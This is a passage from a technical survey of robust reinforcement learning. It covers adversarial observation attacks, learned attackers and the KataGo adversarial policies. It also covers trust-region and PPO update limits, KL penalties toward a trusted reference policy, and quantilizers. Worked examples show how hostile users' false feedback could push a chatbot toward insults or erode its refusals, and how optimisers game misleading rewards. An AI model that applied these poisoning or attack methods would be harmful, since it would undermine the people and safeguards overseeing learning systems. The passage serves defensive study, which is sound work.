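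Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of β and certified each one in a lunar landing simulation, the CartPole pole-balancing task and a machine maintenance problem. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified return, even when the certificate itself was risk-neutral. In the lunar landing simulation, the certified return rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The reason may be similar to what happens in the maintenance problem, where a repair costs 2 before the machine fails and 5 afterwards, and the best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold. A risk-averse policy sets a lower threshold, so it is more likely to order the same repair when the wear reading is slightly wrong. If the threshold is too low, the agent pays for unnecessary repairs.

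The budget in these certificates covers a whole episode. If the limit applies to the total Euclidean distance, an adversary who alters all 400 observations in an episode equally can use only a twentieth of the budget on each. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, allow the full ε at every step. The lunar lander tests also use σ = 0.05, with budgets of up to 1. By the formula above, a budget of 0.2 allows a total variation distance of 0.95, so over most of that range a certificate can guarantee little more than the policy's worst returns. This may be why risk-averse training, which is meant to improve those returns, helped most when the budget was large.

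### Attackers who learn

When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The state is the true state, the adversary's action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker can learn from the agent's behavior without knowing the agent's weights.

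In Ant, where a four-legged robot has to run forwards, ordinary PPO scored 5,687 without an attack and 268 under the strongest earlier attack. The learned attacker reduced this to −872 by making the robot run backwards. A penalised PPO agent fell from 4,292 to 3,412 under the earlier attack and to 2,511 under the learned one. The penalty still helped against an attacker that adapted to it, but the earlier tests had overestimated the agent's robustness.

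The same paper shows that smoothing the network cannot remove every weakness. In a small grid with a goal and several traps, the researchers calculated an optimal policy exactly, without a neural network. An adversary who could report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one still repeatedly drove the agent into a trap, because the policy treated each observation as the true state. A policy that remembered its past observations and actions avoided the traps and earned almost the full reward against the same adversary. Once the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable problem, so its past observations and actions help it infer the true state.

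The researchers therefore alternated between training the agent and training the attacker, and used a recurrent neural network to give the agent memory. Memory alone did not help in Ant, where the score of an agent with no adversarial training fell to −513 under attack. Combining memory, alternating training and the smoothness penalty kept the score at 3,765 against the strongest of hundreds of attackers. In Hopper, increasing only the penalty's weight did not give the same protection, and at the highest weight tested the agent scored only 1,436 even without an attack.

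### Reasoning about the true state

An agent can use its memory more explicitly by working out which true states could have produced its observations. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, point out that penalised policies learn from true states but have to act on false ones. Their agent keeps a belief, which is the set of states it could be in. After each observation, it discards any state too far from what it has just seen, then takes the action whose lowest Q-value across the remaining states is highest. After acting, it replaces those states with the ones they could have led to. Suppose the agent could be in either of two cells, and moving right is worth 8 in one and −10 in the other, while waiting is worth 3 and 2. The agent waits because the lowest value for waiting is 2, compared with −10 for moving right.

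Sun and Zheng apply this worst-case rule both when the agent acts and when it updates its Q-values. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026), Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng asked which of these uses protects the agent. Their method uses the worst-case rule to gather experience under attack, but updates its Q-values with the ordinary formula and acts on the highest Q-value after training. They tested the Q-values from each method twice, choosing actions by the worst-case rule and by the highest Q-value.

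The main test used a five-by-five grid. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 at a gold cell and loses 10 at a bomb, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The adversary can report a neighbouring cell instead of the agent's true position. The table gives averages over 500 training runs, with the last column averaging each run's worst result against any of 21 learned attackers or no attacker.

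| How the agent learned its Q-values | How it acts | No attacker | Worst result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Highest value | 7 | −969 |
| New method | Highest value | 7 | −950 |
| New method | Worst-case rule | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | Highest value | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | Worst-case rule | −687 | −744 |

Most of the protection came from using the worst-case rule to choose actions. Switching to this rule improved the worst result in 89.6% of runs with pessimistic Q-values and in 76.4% of runs with the new method's Q-values. Pessimistic updates added a smaller gain. Gathering experience under attack helped little by itself, since the new method performed about as well as ordinary Q-learning.

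Performance suffered severely, even with no attacker. The agent usually could not rule out three or four cells, and near a bomb the safest action was often one that made no progress. About 70% of undisturbed episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. In 268 of the 500 runs of full pessimistic Q-learning, the agent's worst result came without an attack. A one-cell error is large on such a small grid, which may explain much of the poor performance.

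The rule worked better in CartPole, where the maximum score is 500. Under random noise, ordinary agents averaged 291 and pessimistic ones 484, and pessimism did not lower the score when there was no noise. Adding the worst-case rule to an ordinary agent, without further training, kept its score at 500. But these results come from only five training runs, and in a smaller test the protection largely disappeared when the permitted error doubled. Each decision also took about 34 times as long.

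Sun and Zheng left open whether an attacker could exploit the agent's belief. Venkatesh and colleagues found that on the grid, attackers who could see the belief did more harm than those who could not. Full pessimistic Q-learning averaged −159 against attackers who saw only the true state, and −435 against attackers who also saw the agent's belief. Both scores are better than the −687 it averaged with no attacker.

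### What a norm ball leaves out

Nearly all of these results assume that B(s) is a norm ball, which contains every observation within a distance ε of the true one. This simplifies calculation, but distance in pixels or sensor readings is a poor measure of change in meaning. Rotating a picture slightly can change many pixels greatly without changing what it shows. For a chatbot, a ball containing every message within one character of the original would include harmless misspellings, but also the change from "now" to "not", which ought to change the reply.

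Training against a norm ball does not necessarily protect an agent from other changes. Nie and colleagues cite findings by Ezgi Korkmaz that adversarially trained policies may remain sensitive to perturbations chosen without reference to the policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* (2022), Korkmaz also reported that the directions in which Atari agents are most sensitive are correlated across games. An attacker may therefore be able to reuse a weakness from one game in another. Venkatesh and colleagues mention attacks that use an image-generating model to change what a picture means, but their own tests exclude them.

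An opponent can harm an agent without falsifying its observations. When the blocker in the experiments of Gleave and colleagues lay on the floor, the runner observed its position correctly. The distance between the true and observed states was zero, so the runner would have satisfied every smoothness penalty and certificate in this section while losing 86% of its games. Similarly, a user can steer a chatbot with a long series of genuine messages, each unremarkable.

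Such attacks work because training leaves gaps. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes that one root cause of poor generalisation is that a large environment cannot be explored completely. An opponent that learns can seek out the unexplored parts. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the blocker that had beaten it, and the runner learned to cope with that blocker. Repeating the attack produced a new blocker that beat the retrained runner, this time by tripping it up.

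Even a much stronger agent can have such gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by attacking KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it did not play Go well by normal standards. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring around a small group of stones, then captured the ring before KataGo recognised the danger. Human experts could learn the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

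Go is a favourable case for defence because the rules are fixed, the agent observes the whole board, and its developers can generate unlimited practice games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first trained KataGo on hand-made positions containing the ring pattern, the second alternated between training attackers and training the defender against them, and the third replaced the network with one of a different architecture. Some of the defended programs could resist the original attack, but newly trained adversaries won 91% of games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly with variations on the ring pattern.

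## Limiting the size of each policy update

Smoothness penalties and certificates protect a policy that has finished learning. A chatbot that keeps learning from its users also needs a limit on how much each training update can change its policy.

The best argument for such a limit is that it works even if nobody recognises an attack. In the first section, two displays of feigned anger cut the chatbot's probability of opening with a compliment from 0.95 to 0.05. If each update could move the policy by at most 0.05 in total variation, that change would take at least 18 updates, however extreme the feedback. An operator who tested the chatbot after every update would see at least 17 intermediate versions and could restore an earlier one. With rewards between −1 and +1, no single update could lower the expected reward on one decision by more than 0.1. This bound holds even if the attacker wrote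 the whole batch of training data, because it depends only on the reward range and the distance between the old and new policies. The limit slows an attack, but it does not by itself restrict the total change over many updates.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford wanted to prevent updates from making a policy worse. Ordinary policy iteration estimates the value of every action, then switches to the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the value estimates are wrong by up to e, the new policy can be worse than the old one by 2γe/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that is almost 200 times the error.

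Conservative policy iteration moves only part of the way towards the greedy policy π′:

π_new = (1 − α) · π_old + α · π′.

The guarantee uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. Let A be the average advantage of π′ over the states that the old policy visits, and let m be the size of its largest average advantage in any one state. Kakade and Langford scale returns by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and 1 when rewards do. In slightly simplified form, their bound is

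improvement ≥ α · A/(1 − γ) − α² · 2γm/(1 − γ)².

The gain grows in proportion to α and the possible loss grows with α², so a small enough step always improves the policy if A is positive. With γ = 0.9, A = 0.2 and m = 1, a mixing weight α of 0.005 guarantees an improvement of 0.0055. A weight of 0.01 guarantees only 0.002, and at 0.02 the bound is −0.032, so the policy might get worse.

The α² appears because A covers only the states that the old policy visits. When the mixed policy first takes an action from π′, it is still in one of those states, so A applies. A can be wrong only if the policy takes another action from π′ after an earlier one has led it to a new state, and the probability of taking two such actions is proportional to α².

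Safe steps this small make learning slow. If the method stops once it can no longer find an advantage of about 0.1, Kakade and Langford's bound allows up to 7,200 updates.

### Why old data say little about a distant policy

Suppose a chatbot tells a joke in 1% of its replies. Its logs show how users react to an isolated joke, but they contain almost no conversations with ten jokes in a row, so they provide little evidence of how users would react to a policy that jokes all the time.

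If two policies have a 1% chance of choosing differently at each step, they have about a 37% chance of making the same choices throughout a 100-step episode. If they have a 10% chance of differing at each step, that falls to about 0.003%. In Kakade and Langford's extreme example, an agent moves along a corridor of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, so in practice its data contain no evidence that the goal exists.

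A learner can reweight old episodes by how much more likely the new policy is to produce them, but each episode's weight is the product of the ratios for its individual steps. If each of 20 replies in a conversation is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy, the whole conversation gets a weight of about 38. A few conversations can then dominate the estimate, and an attacker who wrote one of them would have far more influence than an ordinary user.

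### The trust-region bound

Conservative policy iteration works only for mixtures of policies, which are awkward for neural networks. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the guarantee to any pair of policies. It starts from the exact identity that the new policy's return equals the old policy's return plus the discounted sum of old-policy advantages along the new policy's path. The learner has no data from that path, so it uses the states the old policy visited, which gives an estimate L(π_new) called the surrogate objective.

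To bound the error, let α now be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. The policies can then share their random numbers in such a way that they pick the same action with a probability of at least 1 − α. The surrogate already accounts for their first disagreement, so the error comes only from later ones. Adding it up over all steps gives

R(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 4γm/(1 − γ)² · α²,

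where m is now the largest advantage of any action, ignoring its sign. Since the square of the total variation distance is never more than the KL divergence, α² can give way to the largest KL divergence in any state. A learner that maximises the right-hand side at every update never gets worse, provided that it knows the true advantages.

The penalty is too severe to use. With γ = 0.99 and m = 1, its coefficient is 39,600, so a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats gives a penalty of 396. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a limit δ, which they set at 0.01. It finds a direction that should improve the surrogate, scales the step so that the KL divergence is about δ, and then shortens the step if the surrogate has not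 improved. TRPO learned to make simulated robots hop and walk, while an older method with a fixed penalty failed to move them forwards.

The constraint limits the average change across states, so it can allow a large change in a rare state. If a state comes up once in a thousand steps, the policy there could move by 10 nats without pushing the average above 0.01. That is enough to cut an action's probability from 95% to about 0.002%, so an attacker might completely change how a chatbot responds to one rare phrase.

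Second, the guarantee depends on data that have not been falsified. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that even an average KL limit restricts how much one update can lower the return. The proof assumes that the new policy's expected advantage is not negative, since the learner could always have kept the old policy, whose expected advantage is zero. If an attacker has falsified the rewards, the learner may calculate a positive advantage when the true one is negative. The bound is also loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and m = 1, it allows a loss of 1,400, even though returns can differ by at most 200 when rewards lie between −1 and +1.

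### The clipped objective of PPO

TRPO needs costly calculations to respect its constraint. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a cheaper substitute, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each action in the batch, PPO calculates the ratio r between the action's new and old probabilities. It then maximises the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

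where A is the action's estimated advantage and ε is usually 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Once an action with a positive advantage has become more than 1.2 times as likely, making it likelier still no longer raises the objective. The same is true of making an action with a negative advantage less than 0.8 times as likely. The minimum ensures that the clip applies only in these two cases, so the learner can always undo a change that has made the objective worse.

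PPO makes several passes over each batch of data. Without a limit, this often causes "destructively large policy updates". Schulman and colleagues compared limits on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, 0.74 with the best of several KL penalties, and −0.39 without any limit.

### One poisoned update

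Suppose a chatbot opens with a compliment 90% of the time and a plain greeting 10% of the time. Attackers supply all 100 conversations in a batch. They answer the 90 compliments with feigned anger, scored −1, and the 10 greetings with feigned thanks, scored +1. The average reward is −0.8, so each compliment has an advantage of −0.2 and each greeting +1.8.

The table shows which conversations still affect the policy as the probability of a compliment falls. The last two rows show what sincere users would add if the batch contained any.

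| Conversation | At 0.89 | At 0.80 | At 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliment, feigned anger | Pushes down (r = 0.99) | Pushes down (r = 0.89) | No effect (r = 0.78) |
| Greeting, feigned thanks | Pushes down (r = 1.1) | No effect (r = 2) | No effect (r = 3) |
| Compliment, sincere thanks | Pushes up | Pushes up | Pushes up |
| Greeting, sincere complaint | Pushes up | Pushes up | Pushes up |

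Both kinds of false feedback lower the probability of a compliment until it reaches 0.88, where the greeting's ratio is 1.2. The greetings then have no further effect, but the angry answers keep lowering the probability until the compliment's ratio reaches 0.8, at a probability of 0.72. If the learner takes small enough steps, the probability stops falling there, and it would do so even if the attackers could score each compliment −1,000.

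The clip has therefore prevented a collapse, but the policy has moved by 0.18 in total variation and about 0.098 nats in KL divergence. The KL divergence is almost ten times TRPO's usual limit, which would have stopped the update at a probability of about 0.85. The greeting is now 2.8 times as likely as before, although the clip is supposed to cap that ratio at 1.2.

The sincere conversations never lose their effect, which helps the policy recover. However, *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that nothing caps an action's term in the objective when the action has become much more likely and has a negative advantage. An attacker who complains about such an action can therefore have an unusually large effect.

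### Why clipping does not limit distance

The greeting's probability passed its ceiling because the clip only removes an action's own contribution to the update. Updates from other actions can still change that probability, and so can an optimiser with momentum, which keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier steps. A neural network also uses the same weights for different states, so training on one conversation can change the response to another.

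Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that when an action's probability ratio is already outside the clipping range, an update moves it further out if the combined gradient points that way. In their tests, the gradient did so for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. Some ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task, although the clip's upper limit was 1.2.

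Even if every ratio in the batch stayed within the range, the KL divergence could be infinite. Suppose a chatbot opens with a compliment 50% of the time, a greeting 30% and a question 20%, and the batch for some situation contains only a compliment. The update could leave the compliment at 50%, raise the greeting to 50% and eliminate the question. The compliment's ratio would still be 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one would be infinite, because the old policy sometimes opened with a question and the new one never does.

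Wang and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the policy back toward the previous one when the KL divergence between the two exceeds a threshold and the objective has improved. Their method learned faster than PPO and scored higher on their benchmarks. They also found that PPO's clipping helps a lot to keep training stable, even though it doesn't strictly limit the size of each update.

### Step size and direction

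These methods were designed to control sampling error and unstable training. Kakade and Langford were concerned with inaccurate value estimates, and Schulman and colleagues, in both papers, with steps too large for the data to support. Small steps give random errors time to cancel out over many batches, as they tend to do, but an attacker's errors can all point the same way and so may not cancel.

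A limit on step size also leaves the attacker free to choose the step's direction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, showed this by corrupting 1% of the training episodes of simulated robots, reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. TRPO failed completely on all six tasks, despite its KL limit. When they multiplied the rewards by −100, a robot that should have learned to run forwards learned to run backwards, because the corrupted 1% of episodes outweighed the other 99% and left a net signal of −1% of the true one. TRPO scales each step to reach its KL limit, so even a weak signal in the wrong direction produces a full-sized step.

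Zhang and colleagues' remedy, filtered policy gradient, filters the data before choosing the update direction. It fits a model to the batch and calculates how each data point would change that model. It then finds the direction in which these changes vary most, discards points whose changes lie unusually far along it, and repeats until the variation is small enough. With 1% of episodes corrupted, the filtered version performed about as well as TRPO did on clean data. The filter also caught more of the false data as the attack grew stronger.

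An attacker can avoid the filter by making smaller changes to the rewards, but these do less harm. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid robot, ordinary TRPO learned about as well as usual when the multiplier was 4 or less. Zhang and colleagues' theory explains why. When an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of episodes and false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the natural policy gradient, a close relative of TRPO, falls short of the best return by an amount whose bound grows like √ε. The bound for the filtered method, which allows arbitrarily large false rewards, grows like ε^(1/4). Cutting the corruption by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the first bound by a factor of 10 and the second by about 3.

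No method can remove the shortfall completely. Zhang and colleagues construct pairs of environments that an adversary can make indistinguishable, so any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of falling short by ε/(2(1 − γ)) in one of them. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this shortfall is 0.5 out of a possible 100.

This kind of guarantee suits a public chatbot better than a fixed corruption budget, because it allows the number of hostile conversations to grow with the number of users. But the proofs assume that action values are linear in known features and that training starts from a sufficiently varied set of states. The filter also requires a lot of computation for large networks, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether it would work with PPO.

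### Update limits in language-model training

PPO and its variants dominate reinforcement learning for language models, where each action is a token (a word or part of a word) and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. GRPO, a popular variant, estimates a response's advantage by comparing its reward with the average reward for several responses to the same prompt.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why the clip suits this setting badly. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is 100, and the clip removes its gradient even though very little probability has moved. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81 and the clip does nothing. If that common token begins a refusal to help with something dangerous, one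 batch of false feedback could raise the share of users who get past the refusal from 1% to 20% without triggering the clip.

Qi and colleagues also derived a trust-region bound for language models. For a response of T tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty is 2T(T − 1) times the square of the largest total variation distance at any token. With 1,000 tokens, keeping the penalty below 0.1 requires a distance of less than about 0.0002, so the theory does not cover updates of practical size. Their method estimates the total variation distance at each token and, once the distance is too large, blocks updates that would take the policy further away. It trained faster and more stably than GRPO in their tests on mathematics problems.

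Other developers have loosened the limits to speed up learning. *DAPO* (2025) sets separate upper and lower clipping bounds and drops the penalty for departing from a reference policy. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that, without this penalty, the model may move so far from the reference policy that its answers become incoherent. DAPO's default upper bound allows a probability ratio of 1.28 instead of 1.2. When *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the two settings on a mathematics model, the stricter one changed probabilities at fewer positions in the text but by larger amounts, so a tighter clip can concentrate a policy's changes instead of reducing them.

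By 2026, researchers disagreed about whether to fix clipping or drop it. *BandPO* (2026) makes the clipping range depend on each token's probability, while *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) removes the clip. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) uses a smooth penalty that pushes the policy back after it has moved too far. *Trust Region Masking* discards a whole response if any of its tokens exceeds the limit, on the grounds that ignoring only the offending tokens leaves the two policies just as far apart.

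Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, argue for limiting the policy's movement in stages. Their method penalises departures from a reference policy but repeatedly resets that reference to the latest policy, as some of DeepSeek's training recipes do. They prove that with a fixed reference, or none, a basic learning algorithm can need exponentially many steps, because the probability of the best response may fall almost to zero before the policy learns to prefer it. Strong penalties with regular resets avoid this problem. However, each reset also makes everything the policy has learned part of the new reference, including anything it learned from false feedback.

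## Staying close to a trusted policy

A reference-policy penalty, unlike an update limit, always measures change from the same trusted policy. A thousand small steps therefore incur the same penalty as one large step that ends in the same place. The reference might be a language model that imitates human writers, or a chatbot version that its operator has tested thoroughly.

Nobody can list every way a chatbot could misbehave, so nobody can write a reward function that penalises them all. But a designer may well have a policy that almost never misbehaves, which can serve as a reference for training. If training can't make the reference policy's rare behaviours common, the designer is protected against mistakes that nobody thought of, whether they come from a badly written reward function or from users who lie. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*,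 point out that the reference policy need not be trustworthy in every respect, as long as it avoids the outcomes the designer fears. They wrote that developers of all the leading language models used a penalty for departing from a reference policy, though some newer recipes, such as DAPO, drop it.

The usual penalty is the KL divergence from the trained policy to the reference, because it penalises making a behaviour more likely more heavily when that behaviour is rarer under the reference. Suppose training raises the probability of an insult to 10%. If the reference insults one user in a hundred, the divergence is at least 0.14 nats. If it insults one in a million, the divergence is at least 1.06 nats, and if it never insults anyone, the divergence is infinite. The total variation distance can be as low as 0.1 in the last two cases. A limit of 0.1 on total variation would therefore let an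 agent do something catastrophic one time in ten even if the trusted policy would never do it.

### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

Treat a whole reply as one action a with reward r(a). Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[ r(a) ] − τ · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and τ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

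π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/τ ) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(a) · exp( r(a)/τ ).

To check this, rearrange the solution to r(a) = τ · ln( π*(a)/π₀(a) ) + τ · ln Z and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

τ · ln Z − τ · KL(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on π. KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best choice, with a value of τ · ln Z.

Suppose a chatbot can open with a plain greeting, a compliment or an insult, and hostile users have taught it that insults earn the highest reward. The table shows the optimal policy under a strong penalty and a weak one.

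| Opening | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum, τ = 1 | Optimum, τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain greeting | 0 | 60% | 47.6% | 0.7% |
| Compliment | 0.5 | 39.9% | 52.2% | 72.4% |
| Insult | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 26.9% |

Without a penalty, the best policy would insult everyone. The strong penalty keeps insults rare and still lets the chatbot learn that people like compliments. The weak one allows an insult in more than a quarter of conversations.

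If rewards lie between −1 and +1, no action can become more than exp(2/τ) times as likely as under the reference. With τ = 1 this factor is about 7.4, so insults cannot exceed 0.74% at the optimum, even if attackers write all the feedback. With τ = 0.1 the bound gives no protection, because the factor is about 485 million.

The penalty's strength therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing τ by ten, so an attacker who can send arbitrarily large rewards can overwhelm any fixed penalty. Long conversations also weaken the cap, because the exponent then includes the rewards the agent expects later. With ten scored replies and no discounting, total rewards can differ by 20 instead of 2.

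### The penalty as an implicit adversary

Training with such a penalty is also a form of worst-case planning, in which an imaginary adversary tampers with the rewards. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved this for a broad class of penalties. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which rewards the adversary can choose. For the KL penalty,

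max over π of [ E_π[r] − τ · KL(π‖π₀) ] = max over π of [ min over r′ of E_π[r′] ],

where r′ = r − Δ is the altered reward and Δ(a) is the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for action a. In every state, these changes must satisfy

Σ π₀(a) · exp( Δ(a)/τ ) ≤ 1.

The guarantee follows from the derivation above, which works for any function in place of r. Putting Δ in its place shows that E_π[Δ] − τ · KL(π‖π₀) can't exceed τ times the logarithm of the left-hand side of the constraint. That logarithm is zero or less, so

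E_π[r′] ≥ E_π[r] − τ · KL(π‖π₀).

A policy earns at least the value of its penalised objective under any reward the adversary picks from the set. This holds for every policy, including one that is only partly optimised.

The adversary may raise rewards freely, but it can lower one only by raising another in the same state. The exponential makes large cuts hard to offset, and the weighting by π₀ makes cuts easiest to offset for actions that the trusted policy rarely takes. With τ = 1, the adversary can cut the reward for an insult by up to 6.9 but the reward for a plain greeting by only 0.51, and both limits are proportional to τ. This set is sensible because a designer can observe how good the trusted policy's usual behaviour is, but has little evidence about actions it almost never takes.

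The worst case for a given policy is Δ(a) = τ · ln( π(a)/π₀(a) ). The imaginary adversary lowers the reward for actions the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises it for actions the policy takes less often. Against the optimal policy with τ = 1, this makes the rewards for all three openings equal, at about 0.23, so the chatbot could not gain by choosing differently. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

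To illustrate the guarantee, suppose an insult's true value is −1 and the other two rewards are correct. The reference policy then earns 0.20 on average. The strongly penalised policy earns 0.26, an improvement on the reference even though one of its rewards was badly wrong. The weakly penalised policy earns only 0.09, and the unpenalised one earns −1.

The theory predicts this difference. With τ = 1, the true rewards would fall within the set if every opening were worth 0.006 more, so the guarantee of 0.23 holds to within 0.006. With τ = 0.1, the penalised objective is higher, at 0.44, but the true rewards lie so far outside the set that the same calculation guarantees only −0.87.

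Husain and colleagues describe a slightly different adversary, who may choose any reward but is penalized for departing from the given one. This resembles the soft adversary in the section on worst-case planning. Their result also covers the common entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for acting unpredictably. Apart from a constant, this bonus is a KL penalty with a uniformly random policy as the reference. It gives some robustness to false rewards, but a uniformly random policy is a poor reference for the chatbot, which would insult a third of its users if it chose among the three openings at random.

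This protection concerns only rewards. If someone alters a message before it reaches the chatbot, the penalty is zero as long as the trained policy responds to the false message exactly as the reference would. Both sides of the guarantee also assume the same transition probabilities, so it no longer holds if users start to respond differently. The penalty does not fix weaknesses in the reference either. The runner in the experiments of Gleave and colleagues lost to an opponent lying on the floor, and a policy that stayed close to that runner would probably lose too. Cohen and colleagues add that the protection becomes unreliable when the reference is only a learned imitation of the trusted policy.

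### Quantilizers

A KL penalty limits an average change in behaviour, so a policy can make one rare action much more likely if it leaves the rest of its behaviour nearly unchanged. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the q-quantilizer, which caps the increase in each action's probability. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by their estimated reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting the actions by their trusted probabilities. To approximate this with q = 0.1, an operator could draw 1,000 replies from a trusted model, score them and send one of the best 100 at random.

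The rule divides the probability of each action in the top fraction by q and sets all the others to zero. An action on the boundary keeps only the part that falls inside. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before, and for any cost c that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the trusted distribution.

If a reply from the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, a reply from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 0.01. In the example above, the top tenth contains all the insults, so their probability rises from 0.1% to 1%.

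The bound holds for every cost function, so the designer does not need to know the cost. It also holds however wrong the estimated rewards are, even in the worst case, where they rank the most harmful actions highest. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. Any strategy that gave an action more than 1/q times its probability under the trusted policy would break the bound for a cost concentrated on that action. Within that limit, the best strategy gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as it can.

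A limit on KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 stays within ln 10 (about 2.3) nats of its trusted distribution, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 100,000. A policy restricted only by that KL limit could raise the same probability to about 20%.

Taylor's proposal also addresses the objection that an agent aiming only for a good enough result might build or hire a maximiser, since that is an effective way to get such a result. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if handing decisions to a maximiser is rare in the trusted distribution.

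The guarantee is less useful when ordinary behaviour has large hidden costs and benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines an action's true value as its measured reward plus a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than −k under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected measured reward minus k/q. If hidden benefits can be as large as c, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)c/q, which is 9c when q = 0.1. It falls because large benefits may offset large harms in the trusted distribution, and the quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. If the hidden part has no upper or lower limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

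Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading rewards, and they did better than trained optimisers on all three. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a car had to reach a finish line but earned more reward the further right it was, so the optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the optimiser leaned until it fell over. The third task was a pinball game in which players could raise their score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

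Carey's quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01, where the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations is about 38 examples. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Oddly, one of these was pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited sample, while the theorem describes exact sampling from the top fraction.

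### Many decisions in a row

When each decision is quantilized separately, the factors of 1/q can multiply together. Suppose a harm occurs exactly when ten replies in a row come from the top tenth of the chatbot's usual replies, perhaps because each flatters the user a little more than the last. If the trusted policy chooses its replies independently, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A chatbot that quantilizes each reply with q = 0.1 always picks from the top tenth, so the harm becomes certain, and the factor grows from 10 for one reply to 10¹⁰ for ten.

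Quantilizing the whole conversation as one action would keep the factor at 10, and the probability would be at most one in a billion. To get the same protection over ten separate decisions, the designer would need q = 0.79 for each, and over a hundred decisions, q = 0.977. The chatbot would then discard only the worst 2.3% of its possible replies each time, which is close to imitation.

The factor compounds only for harms that depend on a combination of choices. If the harm from each reply is separate and the harms add up, ten replies that each do 0.001 units of harm under the trusted policy would do at most 0.1 in total instead of 0.01. A designer who assumes that harms add up can safely quantilize each reply, but is not protected against a gradual change that does harm only after many turns.

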